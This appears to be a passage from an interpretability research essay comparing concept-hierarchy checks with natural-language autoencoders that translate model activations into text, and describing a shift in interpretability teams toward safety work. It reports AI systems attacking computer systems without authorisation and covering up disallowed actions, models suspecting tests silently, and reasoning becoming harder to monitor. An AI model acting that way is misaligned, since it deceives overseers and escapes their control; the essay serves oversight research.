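This is the best evidence that geometry can reveal something about how a model works, but the test has three requirements. The overseer has to know which parts of the model matter for the task, which already requires interventions. The variants also have to be fairly restricted. If they were as free as Theiss and colleagues' constructions allow, a variant could resemble almost any network, and the test would probably stop working. The test also needs two networks to compare, and a human overseer has no hidden layer. One option would be to build a small network that sorts cases by the human rule, as Sun and Toneva did for their number lists, and use it as the reference. This is much harder for a concept like "deception" than for number lists.

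### Ruling out gross mismatch

Supporters of a hierarchy check can concede that it doesn't prove the ontologies match and still defend it as a screen. A model should be examined before one that passes if its vector for "tree" fails on held-out trees, if it has no such vector, or if it groups nerve agents with medicines. Arguments about networks that could exist do not refute this use, because a screen only has to do better than chance on the models people actually train.

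Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the concepts in an audit are mismatched, and that the check fails 60% of these and 10% of the others. A concept that fails then has a 24% chance of being mismatched, and one that passes has a 2.3% chance. The check would help auditors decide which concepts to examine next, though most of the failures would be false alarms.

But the calculation only works for mismatches that the check can detect. If the problem is that the model has the wrong idea of what causes the camera's image, the check fails 10% of concepts whether or not they have the problem. The chance of a mismatch is then still 5% after a pass, so an overseer would be wrong to take the pass as general reassurance. Nobody has measured these rates for real models. Distance is weakly related to human typicality ratings, which suggests that the rates would be poor for fine distinctions and somewhat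 better for broad ones.

### Reading activations as text

An alternative is to translate activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to do this. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for reducing the error

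|h − R(z)|²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The researchers first taught the two copies with summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, because without this step the verbaliser produced nonsense. At that point, the descriptions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. After training, they accounted for 60% to 80%.

Descriptions written in sentences can express things that a concept tree can't, such as a belief about a particular person in a particular conversation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had come to suspect that the user's first language was Russian. This finding led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in other languages.

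The method also helped AI investigators audit a deliberately misaligned model. Those using it were better at finding the root cause of the model's behaviour than those with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the training data. The hierarchy has not been shown to help with audits in this way.

The descriptions also sometimes change the model's behaviour when researchers write them back into it. Opus 4.6 usually finished a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed rabbits to mice and carrots to cheese in the description, then converted the difference between the two texts into an edit of the activation. About half of the edited runs succeeded, some with odd results such as a mouse in the house of a cat.

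A related tool, the Jacobian lens, uses a linear map to read the concepts in a middle layer as word pieces from the model's vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved it in *Circuits Updates*. It takes less compute to apply than two extra language models, but like the method of Park and colleagues, it depends on a concept having a short name.

### Whether the words mean what they seem to

A text reader's training objective doesn't guarantee that it avoids the ontology problem, even though the overseer never has to choose a taxonomy. If we replaced every description with another one according to a fixed code and taught the reconstructor to decode it, the reconstruction error would be exactly the same. This is the same freedom as that of the matrix Q, with sentences in place of hidden units. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account of the method, explains that the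 developers accept this because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. They can't check a description directly, so they check the reconstruction instead.

In practice, the descriptions stay readable because they start from ordinary summaries and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from how it first wrote. The starting point and the penalty both favour human vocabulary, so a secret code is unlikely. But they don't help if the model's concept differs slightly from the human one.

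This could go wrong in the garden example, where the model has a concept for the rose family but none for trees. For the activation of an apple tree, the verbaliser writes "a fruit tree", the nearest ordinary phrase. The reconstructor learns to map "a fruit tree" to the rose-family vector and rebuilds the activation perfectly. The overseer reads a clear English phrase and has no reason to think of strawberries. A recovered hierarchy would at least have placed the apple next to the strawberry, where someone might notice. With text, the mismatch is in the translation, and fluent sentences make it harder to see. Gemma's use of "lack" to mean a short answer shows that models can give ordinary words meanings people would not expect.

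Text descriptions are not always more precise than a tree, either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the general theme right but sometimes include false details. If a passage mentions a royal dynasty, the description may name a king who isn't in the passage, which gives the reader the right parent concept but the wrong child. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring words are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes.

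The researchers also checked one of the most important uses, detecting when a model suspects a test without saying so. Nobody can observe that suspicion directly, so they varied how realistic the inputs were. The descriptions mentioned a test more often for artificial test transcripts than for real use, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the reader tracks something related to the suspicion. Checking whether the model's idea of a test matches the overseer's would require borderline cases, such as a training exercise or a customer trying out the product.

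The sibling cases in a concept library are suited to testing what a description means. If a description says "fruit tree", the auditor can run the reader on strawberries, palms and pines and see where the phrase appears. In a second test, a person or model that had no part in the training would use the descriptions to make predictions about new inputs. If the verbaliser and the reconstructor share a private meaning, those predictions should contain errors.

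### Anthropic's change of priorities

Some of the largest interpretability teams now judge methods mainly by whether they help with current safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes this change at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, it has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new work that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

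Lindsey gives practical reasons. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems without authorisation and tried to cover up disallowed actions. When this happens, investigators need to know what the model was thinking. Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable way to find out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

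Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's activations directly. Anthropic had already used the text reader of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The false details and half-successful edits in their experiments are reasons not to rely on such a reader alone.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment. Cammarata draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the study of neurons, and thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety, because each explanation narrows down the others.

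The two teams' changes of direction raise the standard that concept hierarchies have to meet, but they aren't evidence that hierarchies fail, because neither change was a test of them. A model's hierarchy is interesting if it agrees with WordNet, but a team that needs results within 18 months will want to know whether it helps find problems that a text reader misses. It might in cases like the rose family, and a direct comparison would take fairly few resources. Researchers could train a model to use a slightly wrong concept under an ordinary name, then see whether investigators find the error sooner with the hierarchy, the text reader or both.
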